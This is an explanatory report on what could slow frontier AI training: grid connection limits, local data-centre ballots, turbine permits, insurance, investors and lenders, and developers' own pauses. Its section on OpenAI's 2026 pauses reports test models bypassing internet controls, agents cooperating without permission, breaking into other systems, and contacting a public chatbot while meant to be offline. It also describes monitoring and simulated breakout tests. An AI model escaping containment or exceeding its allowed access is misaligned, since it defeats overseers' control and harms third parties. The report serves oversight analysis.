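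AEP Ohio, which supplies much of central Ohio, stopped signing new agreements with data centres in March 2023 because its transmission lines couldn't serve them all. The pause lasted until Ohio's utility commission approved new terms in July 2025. Large new data centres must now pay for at least 85% of the capacity they reserve, for up to 12 years, even if they use less. After the commission's decision, requests fell from 30 gigawatts to 13. Many of the withdrawn requests were probably speculative, so the effect on construction was much smaller.

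The federal proceedings mostly aim to connect data centres faster. In October 2025 the Energy Secretary directed FERC to consider new rules for large loads (FERC, 2026). FERC responded in June 2026 by ordering the regional grid operators to fix their own rules. *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* (Sorg and Paullin, 2026) reports that the order fell short of what the Trump administration wanted but put the operators on a "short leash". Commissioner David LaCerte warned that FERC would dictate solutions if the operators failed (Howland, 2026, *6 takeaways from FERC's data center interconnection decision*).

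The operators filed their proposals on 16 November. PJM proposed to study requests from large users and new power plants together in a one-year review, according to Howland (2026), in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*. The review would take longer than the training run in the earlier example, but it would delay only future sites.

PJM's independent market monitor had asked for a much stronger restriction, which would make large users wait in a queue until there was enough generation and transmission to serve them. In November 2025 it filed a complaint asking FERC to find that PJM could refuse users it couldn't serve reliably. FERC rejected the complaint in March 2026, RTO Insider reported.

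Ireland's energy regulator restricted data centre connections in November 2021. It told grid companies to judge applications by whether the local grid had room and whether the site could generate its own power or reduce demand when asked. The grid around Dublin had very little room, and the national grid operator, EirGrid, indicated that it didn't expect to connect new data centres there before 2028.

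Irish data centres nevertheless used about 7.0 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, up from 4.0 in 2021, according to Ireland's Central Statistics Office. Companies that already had connection agreements kept filling their buildings. Annual growth slowed from 31% in 2022 to 10% in 2024, so the restriction may have had an effect, but only over several years.

Ireland relaxed the policy in December 2025. New data centres can now connect if they provide generation or storage to match their demand and, after a transition period, cover 80% of their annual use with additional Irish renewable power. These conditions are expensive, but a company with enough money can meet them.

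### Local votes and moratoriums

American towns and counties control land use, so they can block a data centre even if the utility is willing to serve it. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres. *Data Centers on the Ballot* (Montminy, 2026) found that they chose to limit development in 40 of them. Energy bills and land use were among voters' main concerns, according to *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026).

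The measures varied a lot in strength. Of the 50 on local ballots in all of 2026, Montminy counts 24 bans and moratoriums, including pauses on permits for 180 days or 12 months. Many apply only above 25 megawatts. Ten others were advisory, nine concerned a particular project and seven set approval or zoning rules. Residents' petitions put most of the measures on the ballot, so a frontier developer can't prevent such votes through good relations with a town council alone.

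No state held a statewide vote. Campaigners in Ohio wanted a constitutional ban on data centres above 25 megawatts but didn't collect the 413,487 signatures they needed by July. They are now aiming for November 2027. Maine's legislature passed a statewide moratorium in April 2026, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it.

Texas could matter more than any of these because it has abundant land and energy and several of the largest AI campuses. Ruddock (2026) reports in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* that Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa had urged the outgoing governor, Greg Abbott, to impose a moratorium until the legislature could pass restrictions. Hinojosa takes office in January, the month the legislature meets. A Texas governor may not be able to impose such a pause alone, and landowners with approved projects would probably sue.

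A moratorium usually exempts existing data centres, and often those under construction too. Since the largest sites take up to two years to build, a ban on new projects passed now would mostly affect capacity expected in 2028. A developer turned away by one county can also try another of the more than 3,000 in the United States. A campus like New Carlisle, with the equivalent of about 700,000 H100s, would hold less than 2% of the chips likely to exist worldwide by the end of 2026. Blocking it could still hurt the developer that had planned to use it, because it would provide more than half as much compute as Anthropic was using in total at the end of 2025.

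### Gas turbines in Memphis and Southaven

A developer that can't get enough power from the grid can generate its own. Meta's Prometheus campus is in New Albany, in the part of Ohio where AEP had stopped accepting data centres, and Meta arranged for new gas plants to supply it directly. On-site power takes away much of the grid operator's influence, but under the Clean Air Act, a company generally needs a permit from air-quality regulators before it builds a large source of pollution. Getting one can take a year.

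When xAI opened its first Colossus data centre in Memphis in 2024, the grid could supply only a small part of the power it needed. The company brought in gas turbines on trailers and ran them without air permits, arguing that temporary equipment was exempt. By April 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, which opposed the project, had counted 35 turbines there. Their combined capacity was about 420 megawatts.

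The local health department at first accepted xAI's argument. In July 2025, when the grid was already supplying more of the site's power, the department gave the company a permit for 15 turbines. In January 2026 the federal Environmental Protection Agency clarified that portable turbines aren't exempt from permits just because they are temporary. By then xAI had been training models at the site for well over a year.

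The company did much the same for Colossus 2, which is in Memphis but gets power from turbines across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. Mississippi officials let 27 turbines run there without permits by treating them as temporary equipment. In February 2026, the civil rights group NAACP gave notice that it would sue. The Clean Air Act makes private plaintiffs wait 60 days after such a notice, so the group couldn't sue until April. In March, Mississippi's permit board approved 41 permanent turbines.

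Under air-quality law, a judge or regulator could order a running cluster to shut off its unpermitted turbines even when the grid has no shortage. A cluster that depended on them would lose much of its computing power the same day, and at a site as large as Colossus 2, the effect on the owner could be severe. But in these disputes, neither Memphis nor Mississippi ordered a shutdown. Civil penalties under federal law can reach about $124,000 a day for each violation. Even if each of Southaven's 27 turbines counted as a separate violation, the total would be about $3.4 million a day. Anthropic pays as much as $41 million a day to rent its share of the two Colossus sites, so a company in xAI's position could afford to pay the fines and keep training.

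## Insurers

Fines didn't stop xAI from running its turbines, because the company could afford them. Insurers have a different kind of power, since in some industries businesses can't operate without insurance. The case for using that power on frontier AI has three premises: developers need insurance, insurers can refuse it or attach conditions, and a developer without it has to stop training. Insurers can certainly refuse, but the other two premises are much weaker.

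Nearly all major oil ports require tankers to carry insurance against spills and collisions. In 2012 the United States and its European allies used sanctions to cut off that insurance for tankers carrying Iranian crude, and Iran's exports fell sharply, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS. A European ban on buying the oil also contributed. The insurance sanction worked because ports turn away uninsured ships. Nobody checks an AI developer's insurance before a training run, and no American or European law seems to require insurance to train a model.

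### What cover developers hold

Liability insurance pays for harm that a company does to others. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million in coverage for emerging AI risks, which is small compared with the claims a frontier developer can face. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle one copyright case, and its insurance didn't cover the full amount, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026).

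Anthropic told prospective shareholders in October 2026 that its insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for AI-related incidents, as quoted in *Too big to be insured?* (Zeballos-Roig, 2026). It added that even the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophe, according to *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (Mercer, 2026).

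Developers bear the rest of the risk themselves. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand at the time of that filing. The copyright settlement would have taken about 1% of it. Google, Microsoft and Meta have insured some of their cyber and platform risks through captives, which are subsidiaries that insure their parent company. CSIS reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have explored doing the same.

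Insurers therefore have little bargaining power. Anthropic's computing bill of almost $10 billion for July to September 2026 comes to more than $100 million a day. If Anthropic had a policy the size of OpenAI's, and the insurer demanded a pause in training as a condition of coverage, about three days of idle computers would cost more than the policy's maximum payout.

Directors' and officers' insurance might give insurers more influence, because it protects the people who run the company from personal losses. Some directors would probably resign rather than serve without it. But Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, has allowed companies since 2022 to provide this cover through captives, which are insurers owned by the companies they insure.

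### The exclusions since late 2025

Most business policies were written before generative AI became common and don't mention it. Insurers call this silent cover, and they have started to remove it.

The Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, made exclusions for generative AI available from January 2026. One of them, form CG 40 47, removes general liability cover for bodily injury, property damage and certain other harms such as defamation. The newsletter *P&C Insurance Executive Intelligence* describes a broader form from the insurer W.R. Berkley. It applies to directors' and professional liability policies and excludes any claim arising from the "use, deployment, or development" of AI by anyone. Because the exclusion includes development, it would apply to a lawsuit over how a company trained its model.

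CSIS reports that more than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026. Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers were among those that asked state regulators for permission, and regulators had approved more than 80% of requests by April, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. Approved insurers may not add the exclusion to their policies. AIG, for example, obtained the option to exclude AI but said it had no current plans to use it. No one seems to have counted how many policies contain an exclusion, partly because each state's regulator sees only the filings in that state.

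The AI incidents of summer 2026, in which models broke out of tests and into other companies' systems, didn't start this retreat. The Insurance Services Office confirmed on 10 July that it was drafting exclusions for AI agents, 11 days before OpenAI admitted that its models were behind the Hugging Face break-in. Exclusions were still spreading in November, according to *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026). No insurer is publicly known to have made a developer pause training after the incidents.

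Some insurers are instead offering cover for AI. CFC added explicit AI cover to seven kinds of policy in June. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up, sells up to $50 million of cover to companies that meet its safety standard and pass quarterly tests. These products are too small to give an insurer much power over a frontier developer, but they show how insurers could attach safety conditions to cover.

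CSIS warns that in the worst case, a lack of insurance could bring the AI revolution to "a screeching halt". It is mainly concerned about businesses that use AI. Developers' standard contracts typically limit what they owe a customer to 12 months of fees, with an exception for some copyright claims, so a customer without insurance carries most of the risk. If enough customers cancelled, developers would have less money for training, but this would take much longer than a few months. Anthropic still earned $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, while the first exclusions were taking effect. Fathom, which sponsored the report, also promotes the system of independent safety checks that the report recommends as a remedy.

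### Renewal dates and notice periods

Exclusions take effect when a policy renews, as *The coverage gap* notes, and most business policies last a year. If renewals are spread evenly over the year, half of all policies will still carry their old wording six months after insurers decide to exclude AI. A training run of Grok 4's size takes about 145 days in the earlier example. If it started on a random date, it would have a 60% chance of finishing before the developer's next renewal.

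Insurers can't easily withdraw cover at short notice. California and New York generally require at least 60 days' notice before an insurer declines to renew a business policy. They also restrict cancellation during the policy year to reasons such as unpaid premiums, fraud or a large increase in risk. An insurer could try to argue that a new training run is such an increase. Large companies also buy cover from specialist insurers that are exempt from some of these rules, and the contract then sets the notice period.

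A few reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers, could spread exclusions faster. Many of their contracts renew on 1 January. If they refused to cover AI losses, many insurers would have a strong reason to exclude AI from the policies they sell after that date.

However, the policy in force during a training run matters little, because most of the harm from a model, and most of the lawsuits, would come after its release, when a later policy might apply. A developer worried about losing cover therefore has more reason to delay release than training.

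### Insurance on data centres

Data centre owners do need property insurance, which covers damage from events such as fires and floods, and construction insurance, which covers damage to a site while it is being built. Lenders normally require both, because an uninsured fire could cause them large losses. The 200-megawatt campus in Van Nieuwerburgh's example would cost $8.2 billion.

The AI exclusions described above concern harm that AI does to other people, so they don't affect this property cover. Property insurers look at risks such as wiring, cooling and flooding, which are much the same whether the chips are training a model or ranking advertisements. To slow training, they would have to turn away a profitable customer because of what its computers were calculating, which no property insurer is known to have done.

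If one insurer refused coverage, the owner would just go to another. If many insurers agreed to refuse, they would probably break antitrust law. Trout (2026) points out in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that an American statute exempts insurers from much of that law but not from its ban on boycotts.

Even a complete loss of property cover wouldn't immediately shut down any data centres. Loan agreements often let the lender buy insurance itself and charge the borrower for it. If the lender couldn't find any, it could declare a default, but it would have to decide whether shutting down a working data centre was the best way to get its money back. Companies like Google and Meta could self-insure the sites they own. Losing construction cover would do more to stop new projects, but most of those wouldn't have held working chips for many months anyway.

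### Airlines after 11 September 2001

Airlines came much closer to a sudden halt. They need liability insurance to fly, because governments, aircraft lessors and lenders require it. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, their insurance included cheap cover for harm to people and property on the ground from war or terrorism, but insurers could cancel that cover with seven days' notice.

Insurers gave that notice on 17 September, so the cover would end on 24 September, 13 days after the attacks. They offered replacement cover limited to $50 million, far less than lessors and lenders demanded. Without more cover, much of the world's fleet would have had to stop flying within a week of the notice.

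Governments stepped in before the deadline. President George W. Bush signed a law on 22 September that extended federal insurance to domestic flights and allowed the government to cap airlines' liability to third parties for terrorist attacks at $100 million. Britain and other European countries arranged cover for their airlines. The American programme was meant to be temporary but continued until 2014.

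The US government grounded flights on the day of the September 11 attacks and had begun to let them resume before insurers gave notice that they would withdraw cover. Trout's statement that commercial aviation "ground to a halt" after insurers withdrew therefore gets the order wrong. The withdrawal did force governments to provide cover in the insurers' place within a week. No general grounding followed, even though the notice period was short and airlines couldn't legally operate without cover.

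A government that considered AI essential to defence or the economy would probably respond in the same way. One that wanted to slow AI could decline to help, but that would only work if developers needed the insurance.

### Nuclear power

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 makes liability insurance a condition of an American nuclear reactor's licence. Each large plant must have $500 million of private cover. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the country's large reactors must contribute up to about $160 million per reactor, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. The law caps the industry's liability at that total, and Congress has promised to consider further compensation if damages exceed it.

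Insurers have leverage over nuclear power because a reactor owner that lost its insurance would breach its licence, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could order the reactor to shut down. But Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act to get reactors built, after insurers had refused to cover the full risk of an accident. The Act's liability cap and shared fund made the risk small enough for them to accept. An AI law on the same model might make developers more willing to take risks, unless the insurance came with strict safety conditions.

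### Making insurance compulsory for developers

Yoshua Bengio, a deep-learning pioneer, has called on governments to require AI companies to carry liability insurance, as they do for nuclear plants. The reasoning, as CSIS summarises it, is that insurers would examine developers closely before covering them, and developers would have to spend more on safety.

Trout, a research fellow at AIUC, would start with a mutual, an insurer that the AI companies own together. If that failed, the government could make catastrophe cover compulsory and have insurers provide it through a joint company. Trout argues that even crude premiums that rose with the amount of risky activity would slow the race between developers. The premiums would have to be very high to do this. A developer paying 5% a year for $10 billion of cover would pay $500 million annually, less than Anthropic spends on computing in five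 days.

The main objection is that insurers can't price an AI catastrophe. They normally rely on records of past losses and on customers not all having losses at once. There are no records of AI catastrophes, and a fault in one widely used model could harm thousands of companies on the same day. The Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, judged in 2025 that generative AI fails some standard tests of insurability, including the one for the largest possible loss.

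Trout replies that nuclear insurers priced a catastrophic risk quite well with very little data. By the 1970s they expected a serious incident about once in 400 years of reactor operation, while a government report put it at once in 20,000 years. The insurers' figure was far closer to the actual rate. This is encouraging, but reactor designs changed slowly, and AI developers release new models every few months. Trout accepts that this pace is a problem and suggests that insurers test models directly.

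Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who study cyber insurance, think liability insurers are unlikely to price AI cover in a way that encourages companies to reduce the risks. According to CSIS, they found that cyber insurers competed mainly on price and breadth of cover and enforced their security requirements inconsistently.

How much cover the law requires matters more for slowing AI than how accurately insurers price it. If the law required $300 million, OpenAI could probably comply with the policy it already has. If it required $100 billion from outside insurers, developers probably couldn't buy enough, so the requirement would amount to a ban on training. Letting developers set aside their own money instead would favour the richest, and Anthropic could have set aside even $100 billion from the cash it held in October.

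A July 2026 report by AIUC and others, with co-authors from Anthropic and OpenAI, outlines a middle option of about $500 million in private cover, backed by an industry fund in the low tens of billions. The largest developers could afford that. A regulator could still bar them from training until the cover was in place, which might delay a run by some months. But Congress would first have to pass a law allowing this, and it would be simpler to give the regulator power to stop a run directly.

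## Investors and lenders

Frontier developers and the companies that build their data centres depend heavily on money from investors and lenders. Anthropic alone has signed about $895 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Shareholders can sell their shares, and those with voting shares can try to replace the directors. New investors can refuse to buy the shares a company wants to issue. Lenders can refuse a new loan or, if a borrower breaks the terms of an existing one, demand early repayment.

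### What a fall in share prices does

When a shareholder sells, another investor pays for the shares and the company's bank balance stays the same. Anthropic's shares fell almost to their $83 offer price on their second day of trading. As Zinner (2026) notes in *Anthropic After the IPO*, the drop didn't change how much the company had raised.

A lower share price matters more when a company next issues shares. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, Anthropic could raise $20 billion by selling about 1.3% of the company. At half that valuation it would have to sell about 2.7%, which its owners would dislike but could easily tolerate. A long slump would also make it harder to attract staff with shares and might worry lenders, but none of these effects would take chips away from a training run.

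### Who controls each developer

| Developer | Who can choose most of the directors | Main sources of money |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit | Sales and new investors |
| Google DeepMind | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, with just over half the votes at Alphabet, its parent | Alphabet's earnings and borrowing |
| Anthropic | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Sales, share offerings and suppliers' finance |
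| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Mark Zuckerberg, with about 60% of Meta's votes | Meta's earnings and borrowing |
| SpaceXAI | Elon Musk, with most of SpaceX's votes | SpaceX's other businesses and its June 2026 share offering |

Outside shareholders can't force a change at any of the five companies. After OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, Microsoft owned about 27% of the company, slightly more than the OpenAI Foundation did, but only the foundation appoints directors.

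Anthropic has the most elaborate arrangement. Its trust elects four of the seven directors, and the trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company. The general vote elects the other three, and the founders jointly hold a single special share with 50.1% of that vote, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Amazon owns 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4%, but their shares carry no general vote. Someone who bought every ordinary share on the market would still have only 49.9% of the general vote. Mowshowitz reads the documents as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. Anyone who wanted to stop Anthropic's training through its board would therefore have to persuade trustees or founders.

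Investors could also sue. Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations under Delaware law, so their directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. If such a company is listed, shareholders with $2 million of its shares can ask a court to enforce that duty. But the law protects any informed, disinterested decision that a person of sound judgement could approve, so a lawsuit against a training run would probably fail, and the run would probably end before the case did.

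### Whether investors have slowed a developer over safety

No investor or lender is publicly known to have made a frontier developer slow its training over safety. Shareholders have mostly asked for information:

| Company and date | Proposal | Votes in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, December 2023 | Report on misinformation from generative AI | 21% |
| Apple, February 2024 | Report on its use of AI and its ethical guidelines | 37.5% |
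| Microsoft, December 2024 | Report on how it obtains AI training data | 36% |

All three failed, and even proposals that pass are usually only advice to the board. The process is also slow, because companies vote once a year and long-standing federal rules generally require a proposal to arrive at least 120 days before the anniversary of the release of the previous year's voting papers. Where a founder controls the votes, a majority of the other shareholders isn't enough. In 2019 about two thirds of Facebook's outside investors voted for an independent chair, but Zuckerberg's votes defeated the proposal.

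Investors moved much faster at OpenAI in November 2023, but in the opposite direction. On Friday 17 November, the non-profit's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he hadn't been "consistently candid" with it. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, had no vote and learned of the dismissal only shortly before the public did. Microsoft and other investors pressed for Altman's return over the weekend. On Monday, Microsoft offered jobs to him and his colleagues, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. OpenAI announced his return on Tuesday night, with a mostly new board.

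The directors hadn't said they were acting over safety, so investors weren't knowingly overturning a safety decision. Still, investors seem unlikely to accept a long halt to training, given how hard they fought a change of chief executive. They also had help that they can't count on having again. If the employees had left as they threatened, the board would have had very little company to run, and Microsoft could offer those employees compute as well as salaries.

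Warnings from developers haven't deterred investors. In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. Two months later, Anthropic sold more shares than it first planned, at a price above its expected range, Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation*.

### How long a developer's money would last

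A company's runway is the time until it runs out of money:

runway in months = cash ÷ (monthly spending − monthly income)

Anthropic had $95.6 billion in cash and $36.3 billion in short-term investments on 30 September 2026, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*. Its November offering initially raised about $81 billion. Anthropic (2026) announced that the total rose to $93.5 billion when the underwriters bought extra shares, and that a private sale to seven companies, most of them suppliers, added $26 billion. Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion after fees and payments to existing shareholders who sold. Together with its September holdings, that makes roughly $249 billion.

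The simplest calculation gives no limit at all, because Anthropic's operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used in the first nine months of 2026. A harsher test is to assume that all its revenue disappears:

| Assumption | Monthly net spending | Runway from 30 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Operating cash flow stays as in January–September 2026 | None | No limit |
| No revenue, costs stay as in July–September 2026 | $5.2 billion | 48 months |
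| No revenue, Anthropic pays only its signed commitments | $5.8 billion for a year, then $9.7 billion | 30 months |

The second row takes the $17.5 billion of quarterly operating expenses reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) and subtracts a $2 billion non-cash charge for donations. The third row leaves out salaries and spreads the later commitments evenly through 2030. Without the November money, the runway in that row would have been 18 months. Anthropic could have paid for its compute until early 2028 even if no investor had bought shares in the largest share offering in history and every customer had left on the same day.

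Anthropic's later commitments are a greater worry. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*, thinks the company's annual revenue has to reach hundreds of billions of dollars to cover them. But it might not have to pay the full amount. According to AdValorem's *Anthropic's Amended S-1* (2026), about $213.8 billion of the commitments depend on conditions that haven't been met or come with a right to terminate.

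OpenAI is much more exposed to a refusal. It expects to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). In September it set out to raise $30 billion but cut the target to $20 billion when demand was weak, according to Landymore's *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* (2026). By 6 November it had raised only about $11 billion, according to *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026) from the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网).

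The full $20 billion would cover six months of OpenAI's expected shortfall next year. OpenAI doesn't publish its cash balance, so outsiders can't work out how long its cash will last. But it announced $122 billion of committed funding in March 2026, so a failed round this winter probably wouldn't stop its current training, though it could force cuts later. Radar Digital's *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (2026) puts OpenAI's computing commitments at $750 billion through 2030. Spread over four years, that is about $188 billion a year, nearly four times its current annualised revenue of about $50 billion.

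### Builders that live on debt

Large technology companies still pay for most of their data centres from earnings. The Next Web reported in October that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending, and that the building boom had pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow. Free cash flow is the cash a business has left after paying for new buildings and equipment. A profitable company can make it positive again by building less, so if lenders stopped lending, Alphabet would build less but keep its current data centres running.

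CoreWeave can't fund its expansion from revenue alone. It brought in about $5 billion in 2025 and planned to spend at least $30 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026. Its subsidiaries borrow against their chips and their customers' contracts, and lenders typically release the money in stages as the hardware is installed. If they stopped, work on the next site could halt within weeks.

Higher interest rates would slow development much less than a refusal to lend. If a builder borrowed 80% of the cost of Van Nieuwerburgh's $8.2 billion campus, a two-percentage-point rise in the interest rate would add about $130 million a year, just over 2% of the cost of the computing equipment.

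Calling in existing loans would be a poor way to slow training. A lender generally can't do so until the borrower defaults, for example by missing a payment. Even then, the lender would have the same reason to keep the chips running as it would after a lapse in insurance.

Some of the biggest lenders are also suppliers, with their own reasons to want more training. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Broadcom has agreed to take up to $42 billion of notes from Anthropic instead of rent on chips, at 9% interest, rising to 13% during a breach. Google could make $30 billion of its funding depend on Anthropic's revenue, and AMD's investment depends on how many of its chips Anthropic installs. Large parts of the contracts are secret, but the published conditions give Anthropic more money for growing faster. A financier who cared about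 safety could add the opposite kind of condition, such as a right to withhold the next payment if an outside evaluator found a serious danger, though no such contract is publicly known.

When one backer withdraws, another often takes over. The Financial Times reported in December 2025 that Blue Owl wouldn't fund a $10 billion data centre in Michigan that Oracle planned for OpenAI, but the project found other backers. In March 2026, Bloomberg reported that Oracle and OpenAI had dropped an expansion of their campus in Abilene, Texas, after long talks over financing and OpenAI's changing needs. Microsoft then agreed to rent the space, so the field as a whole didn't lose the capacity, though OpenAI may have.

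### The sell-off of autumn 2026

Shares in the big technology companies fell sharply on 30 October 2026, after a week of earnings reports that made investors doubt whether AI spending could last. Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon had each just signalled that they would keep spending on data centres and chips (Kitson, *Wall Street jitters deepen on doubts over AI spending*, 2026). On 5 November, two days after voters backed local limits on data centres, the S&P 500 fell 4.4% (Stanciuc, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*, 2026). AI shares fell again on 20 November, the day after Anthropic's debut (Morningstar, *AI Stocks Tumble Across the Globe as Slowdown Fears Mount*, 2026).

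No frontier developer is known to have cut a training run in response, and none of the five big spenders is known to have cut its building plans. So far, the companies affected are those that needed new money. Ortutay reported that several technology firms had withdrawn share offerings and that borrowing had become more expensive. The Information reported unsold Nvidia servers and falling rental rates, which could be an early sign that building is slowing. But when rental rates fall, a developer that rents its chips can do more training for the same money.

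Five weeks is too short a time to judge the effect on construction. Some investors expect tighter finance to help the industry. *An AI slowdown that takes some air out of the exuberance* (Ma, 2026) includes a Wall Street view that such limits are "healthy for the durability of the AI boom". If this is right, the limits would reduce the number of new chips now but perhaps increase it later.

### Telecom investment after 2000

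The collapse of telecom investment after 2000 gives a longer view. In the late 1990s, telephone and internet companies borrowed heavily to build networks. The Nasdaq share index peaked on 10 March 2000. Quarterly sales at Cisco, which made much of the equipment for those networks and for ordinary businesses, show how long the money took to run out:

| Quarter ending | Nasdaq at month's end, compared with its peak | Cisco's sales |
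|---|---|---|
| April 2000 | −24% | $4.9 billion |
| July 2000 | −25% | $5.7 billion |
| October 2000 | −33% | $6.5 billion |
| January 2001 | −45% | $6.7 billion |
| April 2001 | −58% | $4.7 billion |
| July 2001 | −60% | $4.3 billion |
| October 2001 | −67% | $4.4 billion |

Cisco's sales kept growing for more than ten months after share prices peaked, then fell by 30% in a single quarter. If AI chip orders followed the same timetable after the Nasdaq's record in October 2026, they would not start falling until about the autumn of 2027.

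By July 2001, Cisco's sales were 36% below their peak. If AI chip deliveries fell that far below what developers expected and stayed there for a year, the installed stock would still reach about 78% of its expected size, assuming it had been expected to grow 2.6-fold that year. A financial crash could therefore slow AI development considerably, but the slowdown would take well over a year from the first fall in share prices, and nobody could choose when the crash started or stopped.

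Telecom networks kept running after their owners went bankrupt. WorldCom, one of the largest American carriers, went bankrupt in July 2002 and kept carrying calls and internet traffic during the bankruptcy. Global Crossing had spent billions of dollars on undersea and overland cables before it went bankrupt in January 2002, and a Singaporean company later bought 61.5% of it for $250 million. If an AI data centre builder failed in the same way, a developer with as much cash as Anthropic could buy its chips cheaply and use them for training.

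## Pauses by the developers themselves

OpenAI's managers stopped training at the company twice between July and September 2026. No government, supplier or investor has publicly made a frontier developer do the same. A company needs no statute or court order to stop a run it controls, and its engineers can do it in minutes. But managers can restart the run whenever they choose, and rivals may keep training in the meantime.

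### OpenAI's two pauses

The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 began when several models that OpenAI was testing bypassed controls meant to keep them off the internet. Agents that should have worked separately began to cooperate, and they broke into parts of OpenAI's research network. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of this to an unreleased research model about the size of GPT-5.6. OpenAI's security monitoring triggered an alert on 19 July, and the company disclosed its part in the break-in two days later.

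OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold for longer and had not started by 26 August. Fortune (2026) reported that smaller training runs, other research and product work continued.

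The longer hold was partly due to Astra, a model OpenAI was preparing. On 7 August the company decided that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability defined in its safety rules. Many Astra workloads stayed paused until engineers had moved them to more secure systems. OpenAI wanted more evidence that its models behaved as intended before starting its largest run, but it published no date or measurable threshold.

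On 20 September, an agent that was supposed to be offline during a test sent queries to a public chatbot. *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) reported that OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models. The company said it would resume after confirming that it had closed the gap in its network controls and testing the system with more simulated attacks. Teams of AI agents then tried to break out and found several previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (BNN Bloomberg, 2026) reported that training resumed on 1 October with internet access barred.

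Accounts of the September pause disagree about its length. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) puts it at 11 days, counting from the incident. But AsiaOne's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) dates the decision to 25 September, which would make it six days. When OpenAI disclosed the incident, one of its staff wrote that use of the most capable models "remains stopped", so at least part of the halt had probably begun earlier.

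### What outsiders could check

OpenAI published its account of the two-week July pause on 18 August, after the pause had ended, and announced the October restart three weeks late. Outsiders had to rely on the company's own account of what had stopped and when.

OpenAI did let two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spend six days investigating at its offices. METR (2026) states that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions beyond what the report notes. But the investigators were studying how the models had behaved in July, not whether training had stopped. In October the two groups described several more weaknesses in OpenAI's systems, which they had found in a separate review. OpenAI told them it had patched the ones affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes.

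### How much time the pauses cost

OpenAI has not published its release schedules from before and after the pause, so outsiders cannot measure how much the pause delayed its later models. Chief executive Sam Altman wrote in August that the company still expected to release new models soon and that the pause "impacts further-out releases", according to a repost of his message. GPT-6.2 Astra was publicly available by early December.

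As a rough upper limit, a two-week stop would lengthen the 145-day run in the earlier example by about 10%, and an 11-day stop by about 8%.

The new safeguards might delay development more than the pauses did. OpenAI estimates that monitoring its models takes extra compute equal to roughly 20% of the inference it monitors. If that applied to the whole 145-day run and the developer added no chips, the run would take 174 days. The added time would actually be shorter, because only part of a training run is inference, but unlike a pause, it would recur with every run.

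OpenAI can now stop a run quickly once it notices a problem. It aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes, and staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't rule out a false alarm in another 30. In 2026, the delay was in noticing the problem. One internal team had seen agents communicating without permission in late May, almost two months before the July pause, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July didn't know how significant the communication was.

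### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next model. Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026) quotes a report that the company moved the start by at least six weeks, from November to January, to give itself time to improve security. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that more than 100 staff are moving to safety work. Chief executive Dario Amodei called the delay "very substantial".

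This delay is longer than either of OpenAI's pauses and came before the run rather than during it. A delayed start is easier to manage because the company can plan other work for the chips, but it is harder for outsiders to distinguish from an ordinary schedule slip.

### From the 2023 letter to a speed limit

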